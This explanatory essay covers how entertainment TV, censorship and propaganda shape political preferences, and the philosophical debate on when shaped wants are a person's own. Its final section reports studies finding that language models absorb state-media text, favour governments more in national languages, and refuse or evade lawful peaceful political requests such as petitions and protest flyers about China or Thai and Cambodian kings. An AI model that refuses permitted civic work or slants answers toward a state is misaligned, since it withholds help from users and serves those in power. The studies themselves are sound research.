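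*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) uses the location of Mediaset's transmitters in 1985, when only about half of Italians could receive it well, to compare nearby towns where terrain made the signal stronger or weaker. These towns had voted alike before Berlusconi ran for office. By 1990 nearly everyone could watch Mediaset, so the study measures the effect of a few extra years of entertainment TV.

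A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by about 0.9 percentage points in 1994. The effect lasted for five elections, until 2008. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, his coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 seats it contested with its main rival in 1994.

Surveys suggest that two age groups account for nearly all of this effect. A stronger signal raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. Both groups watched a lot of television, but Durante and colleagues explain each group's votes differently. Older viewers grew attached to the channels and, once Mediaset introduced news, were 17 points more likely to get their news there. That news favoured Berlusconi, so biased coverage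 may have swayed these viewers, and the entertainment may only have drawn them to the channels.

As adults, the children scored lower in numeracy and literacy, were less interested in politics and joined fewer associations. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more open to Berlusconi, who spoke more simply than other leaders and did best among less educated and less engaged voters. This explanation is more speculative. In military records covering 1.36 million young men, those from towns with a stronger signal scored only 0.02 to 0.05 points lower on a seven-point intelligence scale. The test scores and the votes also come from different sources, so we can't tell whether the people who scored lower were the ones who voted for Berlusconi.

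Adorno and Horkheimer thought entertainment could reconcile people to the existing order even without a political message. But early viewers of Mediaset were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, and they were no more conservative about abortion or same-sex couples. In 2013 the effect on support for Berlusconi's party disappeared, and towns with a stronger early Mediaset signal gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party. The channels seem to have made some viewers more open to populists in general, including Berlusconi's rivals.

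He may not have intended any of this. He and several associates have said that he had no plans to enter politics until 1992–93, and his early transmitters came from local stations he had taken over. A ruler who wanted the same result would have to wait years for the children to reach voting age, and they might then vote for another populist.

### Students who ignored the uncensored internet

Interest in the news is also a preference, and a ruler has less need to hide the news from people who don't want to read it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether students would read uncensored news if they had access to it. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave some of the students 18 months of free access to a tool for getting around China's internet controls. Nearly half never activated it, and almost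 none of the students who activated it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For four months, these students could win small rewards in quizzes whose answers appeared on sites such as the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Many started reading foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped. About a year later, they still knew more about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. They were also more willing to pay for access.

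The students' earlier lack of interest could therefore be changed. They valued foreign news more highly once they had read some, which suggests they had underestimated what the sites offered. By contrast, most of the Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN went back to Fox. They had always been free to watch CNN and had chosen not to, whereas many of the students had little experience of foreign news to judge it by.

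The experiment doesn't show that censorship caused the original lack of interest. Students in a free country might also ignore a free subscription to foreign political news, and Chen and Yang had no such students for comparison. The changes in what students said about the government are also less certain than the changes in what they read, since such answers can be risky in China.

According to the theory of informational autocracy, a ruler must stop informed people from telling everyone else what they know. In Beijing, students who read foreign news passed only a little of it on to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more people gained access to foreign news, because few would look for political news and those who did would tell few others.

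### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains in *Censored* (2018) why a government may not need to block information completely. She distinguishes censorship by fear, friction and flooding. Suppose the woman from the parade hears a rumour that the fuel shortage is worse than state television reports. Fear keeps her from looking into it if the police have arrested people who did. Friction makes the information slower or more expensive to get, such as when a page takes two minutes to load or she has to pay for a tool. Flooding means publishing so much other material that a search for "fuel" brings up a hundred cheerful stories about a new refinery.

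Fear works only if people know about the threat, but a known threat also reveals that there is something to hide and can provoke anger. Roberts therefore thinks that the Chinese government uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and other prominent people, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else. A slow page may just look like a bad connection, and a reader of cheerful stories may never realise that anything is missing. Such light barriers won't stop someone who badly wants the information, but they can work because most people aren't very interested in politics and will probably read something else rather than wait two minutes.

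Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, concludes from Roberts's work that people can resist censorship only if they notice it and want the missing information enough to go and get it. Both conditions held when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Many people had used it every day for pictures of food and friends, so they noticed at once. William Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led many of them to get tools for reaching blocked sites and then join Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked years earlier. People who had wanted only their photographs back also gained access to political news.

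Friction may also help explain why the students in Beijing were so uninterested. If foreign news is always a little hard to reach, few people read enough of it to learn whether they would like it. The quizzes gave students a reason to try it. If this explanation is right, censorship can reduce people's desire for information without persuading them of anything.

Researchers have better evidence of how governments use flooding than of how it affects people. In a 2017 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts rarely argued with critics and mostly praised the country or changed the subject. The study did not measure how many readers lost interest in a protest as a result.

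### Propaganda that tries to entertain

Entertainment can also attract people to a political message. Talgatova cites a study of Russia between 2013 and 2015, which found that government-controlled news sites drew visitors with celebrity gossip and similar pages, and that these visitors then reached political coverage. In China, state media have increasingly made the message itself entertaining. Zhang and Liu (2025) call this "soft propaganda" in their working paper *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, which traces its growth in about seven million posts by 96 state media and government accounts. Uplifting "positive energy" stories rose from no more than 5% of posts in 2009 to about 21% in 2023.

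Zhang and Liu then ran two online experiments with more than 8,000 people in all. They first asked participants to choose one of two headlines to read, or neither. When one was a serious headline about the government's campaign against poverty, 49% chose it. When a livelier headline on the same subject replaced it, only 24% chose the new one, and more people chose to read nothing. Adding a headline about a meteor shower drew some readers away from the serious story but did not attract people who would otherwise have read nothing.

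The gap is large, but the headlines differed in more than tone. The serious one said that all 832 of China's poor counties had escaped poverty. The lively one said that a helicopter had built a road for a year, which some people may not have understood. Zhang and Liu found similar results for stories about corruption and the Winter Olympics, so one odd headline probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

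In the second stage, Zhang and Liu randomly assigned articles to participants. Those who read a softened article felt no closer to the government than those who read nothing. But the serious article had no effect on closeness either, so the result is as much evidence that any single article is weak as that entertainment is.

Zhang and Liu argue that soft propaganda is less effective because it drives away readers whom serious propaganda would have persuaded. They estimated how participants would feel about the United States if they could choose what to read. The Chinese coverage of the Olympics was meant to make people dislike the United States, so a lower score means it worked better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 34 when both headlines were serious and 41 when both were entertaining. Zhang and Liu treat this difference as real, but their margins of error are wide enough that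 it could be due to chance.

Zhang and Liu say that these results, which are for written posts, may not apply to video, television or film. The patriotic clips that Mattingly and Yao tested, for instance, did make Chinese viewers angrier at foreigners. A drama also has much more time to involve its audience than a headline does. Talgatova describes research on Chinese dramas in which officials expose and punish corruption. Viewers became more likely to think that the state could solve such problems, which is a change in their beliefs about the government rather than in what they want from it.

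### Control of things that aren't political

Much information control has no obvious connection to politics. Talgatova cites a recent estimate that about 70% of the material censored in China is non-political, including pornography. Chinese regulators have told broadcasters to avoid guests with tattoos or a background in hip-hop. In 2021, they issued rules against "feminine-looking men" on television. Talgatova notes that democracies also restrict some harmful material, but would not regulate entertainers in this way.

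Rulers may censor entertainment to shape taste, by letting audiences see only the kinds of people the state approves of. But they may also censor to please supporters whose tastes already match the rules, in which case the existing preferences of some citizens shape the censorship. Under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, for example, the censorship of "immoral" material suited conservative Catholic groups. A ban can do both, satisfying older viewers while limiting what their grandchildren see.

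Russia has gone further and tried to control how people talk about having children. In 2023 Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, endorsed a proposal to classify the "childfree" way of life as an extremist ideology, and in late 2024 Russia banned material that promotes it. The Brazilian study makes it plausible that what people see on screen can affect how many children they have, but Brazilian women saw small families in stories they loved and watched almost every night. Removing childless characters from Russian television would not make large families look as attractive to viewers or help them afford more children.

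## When a shaped preference still counts as a person's own

Everyone's wants have causes. Suppose one teacher gives a seven-year-old girl gold stars and praise until she loves to read, and another uses the same rewards until a boy reveres the ruler. Neither child chose the lesson or could have judged it beforehand. Many people will feel that something went wrong only in the boy's case, but adults caused both wants, so the fault can't simply be that an adult caused his.

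We can't solve the problem by discarding every want that comes from upbringing either. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive careful reflection on the facts, with no influence from prestige, reward, punishment or value-laden language. He expected this to remove attitudes people absorb from their culture rather than from experience, such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, replies that the procedure would remove too much. A child nobody had taught might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a love of free speech. The procedure would probably remove the boy's reverence, along with much that we would want the girl to keep.

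### Wants that adjust to the options

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we judge a policy only by whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Jon Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them because he could not have them. He calls this an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting their wants to the few options they have. They do this without noticing, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less.

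Nussbaum quotes Elster's suggestion that we can rule out such wants by asking whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a man wants to salute the ruler and could safely stay at home, necessity has not produced his want. The girl fails this check at school, where she has to learn to read, but passes it as an adult, when nobody makes her open a novel. The boy may never pass if refusing to salute remains dangerous. But that doesn't prove his reverence is adaptive, because he might feel it even if refusing were safe.

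A more serious weakness is that Elster's account of sour grapes doesn't cover most propaganda. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but the boy never wanted a different ruler in the first place. Elster treats wants that someone else plants on purpose as a separate problem, manipulation. He thinks these wants also lack autonomy, meaning they are not fully the person's own, but he never defines autonomy satisfactorily. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that without such a definition Elster cannot explain why adaptive preferences, such as the fox's, are bad. Forming unconsciously can't be enough to make them bad, since most wants form that way, including the desire for sleep.

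The account also rules out too many preferences. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks most people do well to adjust such ambitions to what they can achieve.

Colburn proposes that a want is not a person's own if it depends on covert influence, meaning that she couldn't keep the want if she knew what explained it. The fox presumably couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew why he thought so, whereas the girl can know all about the gold stars and still love reading. But a ruler can pass this test by being open about his influence, as the Chinese government was about its new politics textbooks, provided the influence still works.

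Neither Elster nor Colburn has to decide what would be good for the boy, which is an advantage if we don't trust anyone to decide that. But it also gives them little basis for objecting to a ruler who openly teaches children to want very little.

### What people are able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen, whose work Nussbaum develops, looks at what people's lives are like as well as what they say they want. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. Sen concludes that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation. They may also have felt unable to complain to a stranger, in which case the figures are weaker evidence of what they wanted. But if Sen is right, people can adapt without ever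 having wanted anything better, so his account, unlike Elster's, can include lifelong schooling.

Nussbaum argues that we can't tell harmful adjustment from the healthy kind without saying what people have a right to. She judges by capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished, safe from violence and able to plan their own lives. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she talked to malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to think about it. Nussbaum did not consider their contentment a reason to leave them without clean water.

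The girl's love of reading easily meets this standard because literacy makes so many other things possible. The boy's reverence fails if it leads him to accept having no vote and no right to criticise the government. If he reveres a king with no power, the same feeling may deprive him of nothing and so meet the standard.

The capability standard is less useful for judging the methods used to shape preferences. If a ministry hypnotised children into wanting to read, the desire would increase their capabilities, but we might hesitate to call it theirs. Nussbaum could reply that hypnosis bypasses practical reason, which is one of her central capabilities. That seems right, but then the objection is to how the desire arose rather than to what the children want.

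Her approach openly relies on a prior view of what is good for people, so it faces the "real interests" objection to Lukes. She tries to limit the danger by asking governments to give people the ability to do things without forcing them to do them. She also thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh liked the changes and would not have chosen to go back. She replies to critics who call this brainwashing that tradition and intimidation can also weaken people's wish for freedom, so leaving existing wants alone is not neutral.

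The philosopher Serene Khader worries that dismissing people's preferences as products of oppression insults the people this criticism is supposed to help. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that oppressed people often choose reasonably among bad options. Suppose a father enrols his son in the ruler's youth league because members get university places. He wants his son to get a degree and may not revere the ruler at all. An outsider who thinks propaganda has deformed his preferences has mistaken a practical choice for support for the ruler.

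Khader therefore faults a want for failing to lead to a flourishing life, without claiming that the person lacks autonomy. She defines an inappropriate adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that arises in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The girl's love of reading is clearly not such a preference, and neither is the boy's reverence if he grows up healthy, prosperous and adoring. The definition still requires a view of what flourishing is, though Khader keeps hers fairly general. Taken strictly, it also excludes any want so deep that nobody could be persuaded out of it, which seems wrong when the want comes from very successful indoctrination.

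Bargaining doesn't explain every case. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination after getting access to small loans meant to free them. If they had deferred to their husbands only because they lacked money, we would expect the loans to make some difference. The essay argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor the theory of rational choice under constraint explains these women satisfactorily. It instead explains their preference by their need for social recognition, which a loan may not provide.

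### Whether the person would object

Some philosophers let the person who has a want judge whether it is her own. Gerald Dworkin, building on the work of Harry Frankfurt, describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order wants. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes rejects that want, while a girl who is glad that she loves books accepts hers.

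Colburn recalls an objection from Marilyn Friedman, who imagines a woman raised to want to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. On Dworkin's account, she should try to get rid of her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more autonomous than her wish to be rid of it, because upbringing can shape both people's wants and the standards by which they judge them.

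John Christman tries to determine whether a want is a person's own by looking at its history. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, calls this kind of view common among theorists of autonomy. Under Christman's conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a want is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

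The girl probably wouldn't object to the gold stars. The boy might be furious to learn that the ministry wrote his favourite songs to stop people asking about the price of bread, and if so, his reverence would fail Christman's test. Christman can reach both verdicts without deciding what is good for either child. But a woman whose teacher beat her into learning to read could hate how she learned and still love books, and it would be strange to say that this love isn't her own.

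It is also hard to know what anyone would have resisted at seven, and children often resist harmless lessons such as spelling. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, acknowledges that making self-reflection central seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, explains that Christman later wanted to drop the condition that people identify with their wants and to require only that they not be alienated from them. Quante criticises the change. The weaker condition does seem easier for the ruler to meet, since it requires only that the boy feel comfortable with his reverence.

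Much therefore depends on what counts as inhibiting reflection. A school that punishes questions clearly inhibits it. It is harder to judge a school that answers questions kindly but never mentions that anyone else could govern, and Christman's conditions might count the preferences it teaches as the students' own.

### Whether the belief survives its history

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams asked a similar question about beliefs that justify someone's power. He called it the critical theory test, after the tradition of Adorno, Horkheimer and Marcuse. He started from the principle that coercion cannot by itself make a system legitimate. If disadvantaged people accept a justification of the system mainly because powerful people caused them to, their acceptance doesn't justify anything.

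Williams saw that power also produces perfectly good beliefs. Many pupils listen only because they have to be in school, and he called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". So he asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose the boy, now twenty, believes that the ruler governs justly. Williams's argument would take him through these steps:

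1. He realises that he believes it only because teachers who belong to the ruling group trained him to.
2. He sees that their authority to teach it comes from the system itself, so they are in a sound position to call the system just only if it is just.
3. He notices that there is a good explanation of why they would teach this, and even sincerely believe it, whether or not it is true. It supports their own position.

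Their teaching therefore gives the boy no reason to believe that the ruler is just. The ruler may still be just, but the boy needs other evidence.

The girl's lessons are different because, as Williams points out, there is no obvious reason to teach children mathematics or geography unless there is at least a good chance that what they are taught is true. The lessons also suggest other ways to check whether it is true. Similarly, a girl who has heard that reading is useful can test this by trying to read a bus timetable.

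Teaching is education to the extent that pupils can check it without relying on the teacher's authority, and it becomes indoctrination when its only support is the word of the people whose power it protects. This test distinguishes the two better than the subject or the teacher's sincerity does. Democracies can fail it too, for example when pupils believe elections are fair only because a government textbook says so, and nobody has shown them how officials count the votes.

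The test requires evidence that power caused the belief, not just that the belief benefits the ruler. It is little help with feelings that involve no belief, such as a warm glow at the sight of the ruler's portrait. But it assumes very little about people's interests, only that they don't want to be in someone else's power without realising it.

The main difficulty with the test is deciding what standards people should use to judge how they came to hold their beliefs. Williams admits that almost anything will pass if they rely entirely on the beliefs they already have. If an outsider supplies all the standards, the test adds nothing distinctive. He proposes starting from people's own beliefs and imagining them asking one critical question after another. In practice, he says, an influence from outside the society often prompts this questioning.

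### Ideals turned against themselves

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Jason Stanley looks for the fault in the message. He describes "undermining propaganda", which presents itself as embodying an ideal but tends to erode it. If a ministry runs a campaign called "Reading sets you free" and bans every book it hasn't approved, it uses the ideal of a free mind to restrict people's minds. Stanley argues that people overlook such contradictions because of flawed ideological beliefs that they find hard to revise. Parents who are already sure that foreign books are harmful may see no conflict between the slogan and the ban.

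The boy's lessons count as undermining propaganda if they call the ruler the people's free choice when nobody is allowed to run against him. But a teacher who says that children must obey the ruler because God chose him may not be undermining any ideal she invokes. Her lesson might belong to Stanley's separate category of supporting propaganda, which promotes an ideal by emotional or other non-rational means.

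Stanley doesn't need to know the boy's real interests, but he does need to know what freedom or democracy requires, and people disagree about that. His account also can't show whether the reverence is the boy's own, because the boy might see through every slogan and still love the ruler.

### Conditioning that people endorse

Suppose the boy is now forty. He has read the ministry's files and knows who wrote the songs and why. He salutes, although he is free not to. He says he is as grateful for his schooling as the girl is for hers, and he is bringing up his son the same way.

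The man passes Elster's check, since he could do otherwise. He also passes Colburn's, because the influence has survived his learning about it. Christman could object only by showing that the lessons still inhibit the man's reflection, which is difficult when the man has reflected for years. Williams can point out that the man is trusting the ruler's own teachers about the ruler, but he may have learned as a child that they are the people to trust. Williams condemns cruder conditioning, like that in *Brave New World*, where people, unlike this man, never ask whether their society is just.

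Nussbaum can still say that he is missing something he has a right to, but only because she doesn't treat his own judgment as final. Deferring to his judgment may mean deferring to the people who shaped it, while overruling it requires a standard he hasn't accepted. He can add that the girl, too, judges her schooling by standards she learned there.

One difference is that the girl's schooling gave her the means to question it. She can read a book arguing that reading is a waste of time, and might be convinced. So it would help to ask the man what the ruler could do to lose his reverence, and whether he would hear about it. If he has a serious answer, his reverence seems much more his own, even though he learned it at seven. If nothing could count against the ruler, the man's endorsement may be another result of the conditioning, and gives us little reason to think the conditioning was harmless.

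He might reply that a mother's love for her son doesn't depend on evidence either, and nobody says her love isn't her own. That is a fair objection to relying on evidence alone. But her son did not arrange her upbringing to make her love him, while the ruler arranged the man's upbringing for that purpose and has benefited from it ever since.

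## How states and developers shape what language models say

The woman at the parade could now ask a chatbot whether her president governs well. Companies build chatbots on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in text that comes largely from the web. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct prediction more likely next time. If most of the text about a president praises him, the model learns to predict praise after his name. In the later stage, called post-training, developers use sample answers and ratings to adjust how the model replies and which requests it refuses.

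A government can influence a language model's pretraining by filling the web with its own text, even if it has no authority over the developer. To influence post-training, it has to order, pay or persuade the developer, which may have political aims of its own. Both kinds of influence can continue after training, because developers can give a finished model standing instructions and a model that searches the web can find the government's text.

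### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of influence through pretraining. The studies focus on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a state body has scripted or selected, wherever it appears. The Chinese collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's official doctrine. Commercial newspapers also print the scripted articles, so readers may not recognise them as official.

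In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 190 million Chinese web documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

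Using text matching, the researchers found about twelve times as many documents that matched state-coordinated media as documents that matched Chinese Wikipedia in the same dataset. Only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what text their models could reproduce. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Those phrases were probably in the training data, but they did not necessarily come from a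 state newspaper, since foreign reporters and critics quote official language too.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the training had no effect.

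All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

This is the best evidence in the article that state media can cause a change in a model's answers, because the researchers controlled what the model learned from. The 80% measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The model also saw the state's articles at the end of pretraining, when text probably has the most influence. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely this resembles how companies train commercial models.

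### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected the small model's answers most in Chinese and in languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If state media had influenced commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could not tell which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants judged that answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

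The researchers repeated the comparison with more models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. They found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

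The small-model experiment is evidence that the pattern does not arise only because people who write in Chinese like China's government more than people who write in English do. In that experiment, scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese text. Ordinary text is also a biased sample of opinion. Where censors delete criticism and people are afraid to write it, the web contains mostly what Scott called the public transcript. A model trained on that text will learn insincere praise and very little of what people said to each other in private.

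The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Turkmenistan and Norway, that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models favoured its government in the national language than in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little between languages or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

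Waight and colleagues point out that this result is correlational. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online and which of them do. They think each of the six studies could have other explanations, but that state control of the media best explains all six together. They also think the influence has so far been indirect and unintended. Most of these articles were presumably written for human readers, but a government that knows about the effect now has a reason to write for the models as well. The result does not show whether such answers change users' minds.

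Most of the commercial models in the article are now old. The researchers collected the answers for the Chinese-English comparison from November 2023 to September 2024, and those for the 37 countries in early 2025. They have since repeated several tests on a project website. The site's page *Memorization Evidence* covers ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer replies, which gave them more chances to produce a match.

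The other two patterns don't depend on those changes. The newer models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, shows the same relationship between press freedom and the models' answers. Developers could hide the measurable difference between languages, for instance by having the model translate every question into English first, but the state's text would still be in the training data.

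### State media from 136 countries

Chinese is one of the most common languages on the web, so even a large state has to compete with a lot of other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large training datasets for state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separated them from outlets where a government controls the editorial line.

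In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, because state media as a whole, controlled and independent, shrank from 0.36% of those pages to 0.19%. Most of the recent jump in their share of state media happened because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages for training. The size of the rise also depends on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year. Unlike the 2024 version, it counts American government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media rises from 33% to 82%.

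State media supply a much larger share of web pages in languages with little other text. Their share is 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. (The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% in CulturaX, probably because Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites and not copies elsewhere.) Some state media are independent of government control. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, state media supply 7.7% of pages, all from independent outlets. In Belarusian, government-controlled outlets supply about 60% of the state media pages, or nearly 5% of all pages in the language.

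A chatbot that searches the web can also draw on state media while answering. Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media and then asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when AI systems cited a country's own news outlets, 16.7% of those citations went to state-controlled media if researchers asked in the country's language, compared with 6.0% if they asked in English. A citation shows readers where a claim came from, but when a model repeats something it learned in pretraining, they can't tell whether it originated with a government.

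### Chatbots that reject false stories

Chatbots can correct government propaganda instead of repeating it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the mistake.

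On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google, whose summaries did better than Bing's, objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context.

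In June 2024, NewsGuard had found that ten chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in about a third of their responses (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). Comparing the two tests is not a sound way to measure progress, because a third of the approaches NewsGuard used in 2024 deliberately asked the chatbot to produce disinformation.

NPR's result is compatible with what Waight and colleagues found. NPR asked in English about recent events that fact-checkers had already investigated, so a chatbot with a search tool could look up the answer. Waight and colleagues mostly measured how favorably models described leaders and institutions, which fact-checkers can't rule true or false. A chatbot could correct the story about the monastery in English and still describe the Russian government more favorably in Russian. Lippmann's point about officials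 also applies here, because a one-sided picture need not contain any false statement.

### What models refuse to do

A model can also support those in power by declining to help their critics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

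| Where the developers are based | Refused when the request concerned China | Refused for a foreign democracy | Refused for an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed the city names to Chinese ones, Kimi declined and suggested official channels instead. The task was otherwise the same, so general caution can't explain the refusal.

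The Chinese models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them complain. Across all three settings, they refused about 42% of requests to criticise the government and about 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. Fear of bad opinions alone would not explain why a ruler would discourage a rally in his favour. But people who can organise one rally can organise another, and in Kuran's model a government falls when enough people see others in the street. Earlier research found that Chinese censors had a similar priority, leaving much criticism online but removing posts that could bring people together.

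The models still refused far more criticism than this priority would require. Three of the four Chinese models correctly classified such criticism as involving no organising 95% of the time, so confusing criticism with organising doesn't explain their refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company may make its models refuse too much because the authorities could punish it if they refuse too little. If so, the government loses information about what is going wrong, which it gets from the complaints it tolerates.

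When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese rather than English, the models refused outright less often but were more evasive. They sometimes referred the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was useless. Such replies made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An evasive answer may not look like a restriction, much like the slow web pages in Roberts's account of censorship.

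American models were more cautious about China as well, although Chinese law does not govern what they tell users outside China. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a broader test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten American and Chinese models for political criticism of governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer ones.

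Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the requests for flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties, such as those for insulting a monarch. These refusals may be meant to protect users who could go to prison, but they also protect the kings from critics abroad. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently build a model without these restrictions.

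### Orders and instructions

China controls its developers directly. Its 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues still treated these rules as the governing framework in September 2026. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

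That is what we would expect if a developer had followed political instructions, but it doesn't prove that the rules were responsible. DeepSeek may also have trained its model on more Chinese state media than OpenAI did. Liu and colleagues make the same qualification about refusals, because Chinese and American developers differ in their data and methods as well as the laws they obey.

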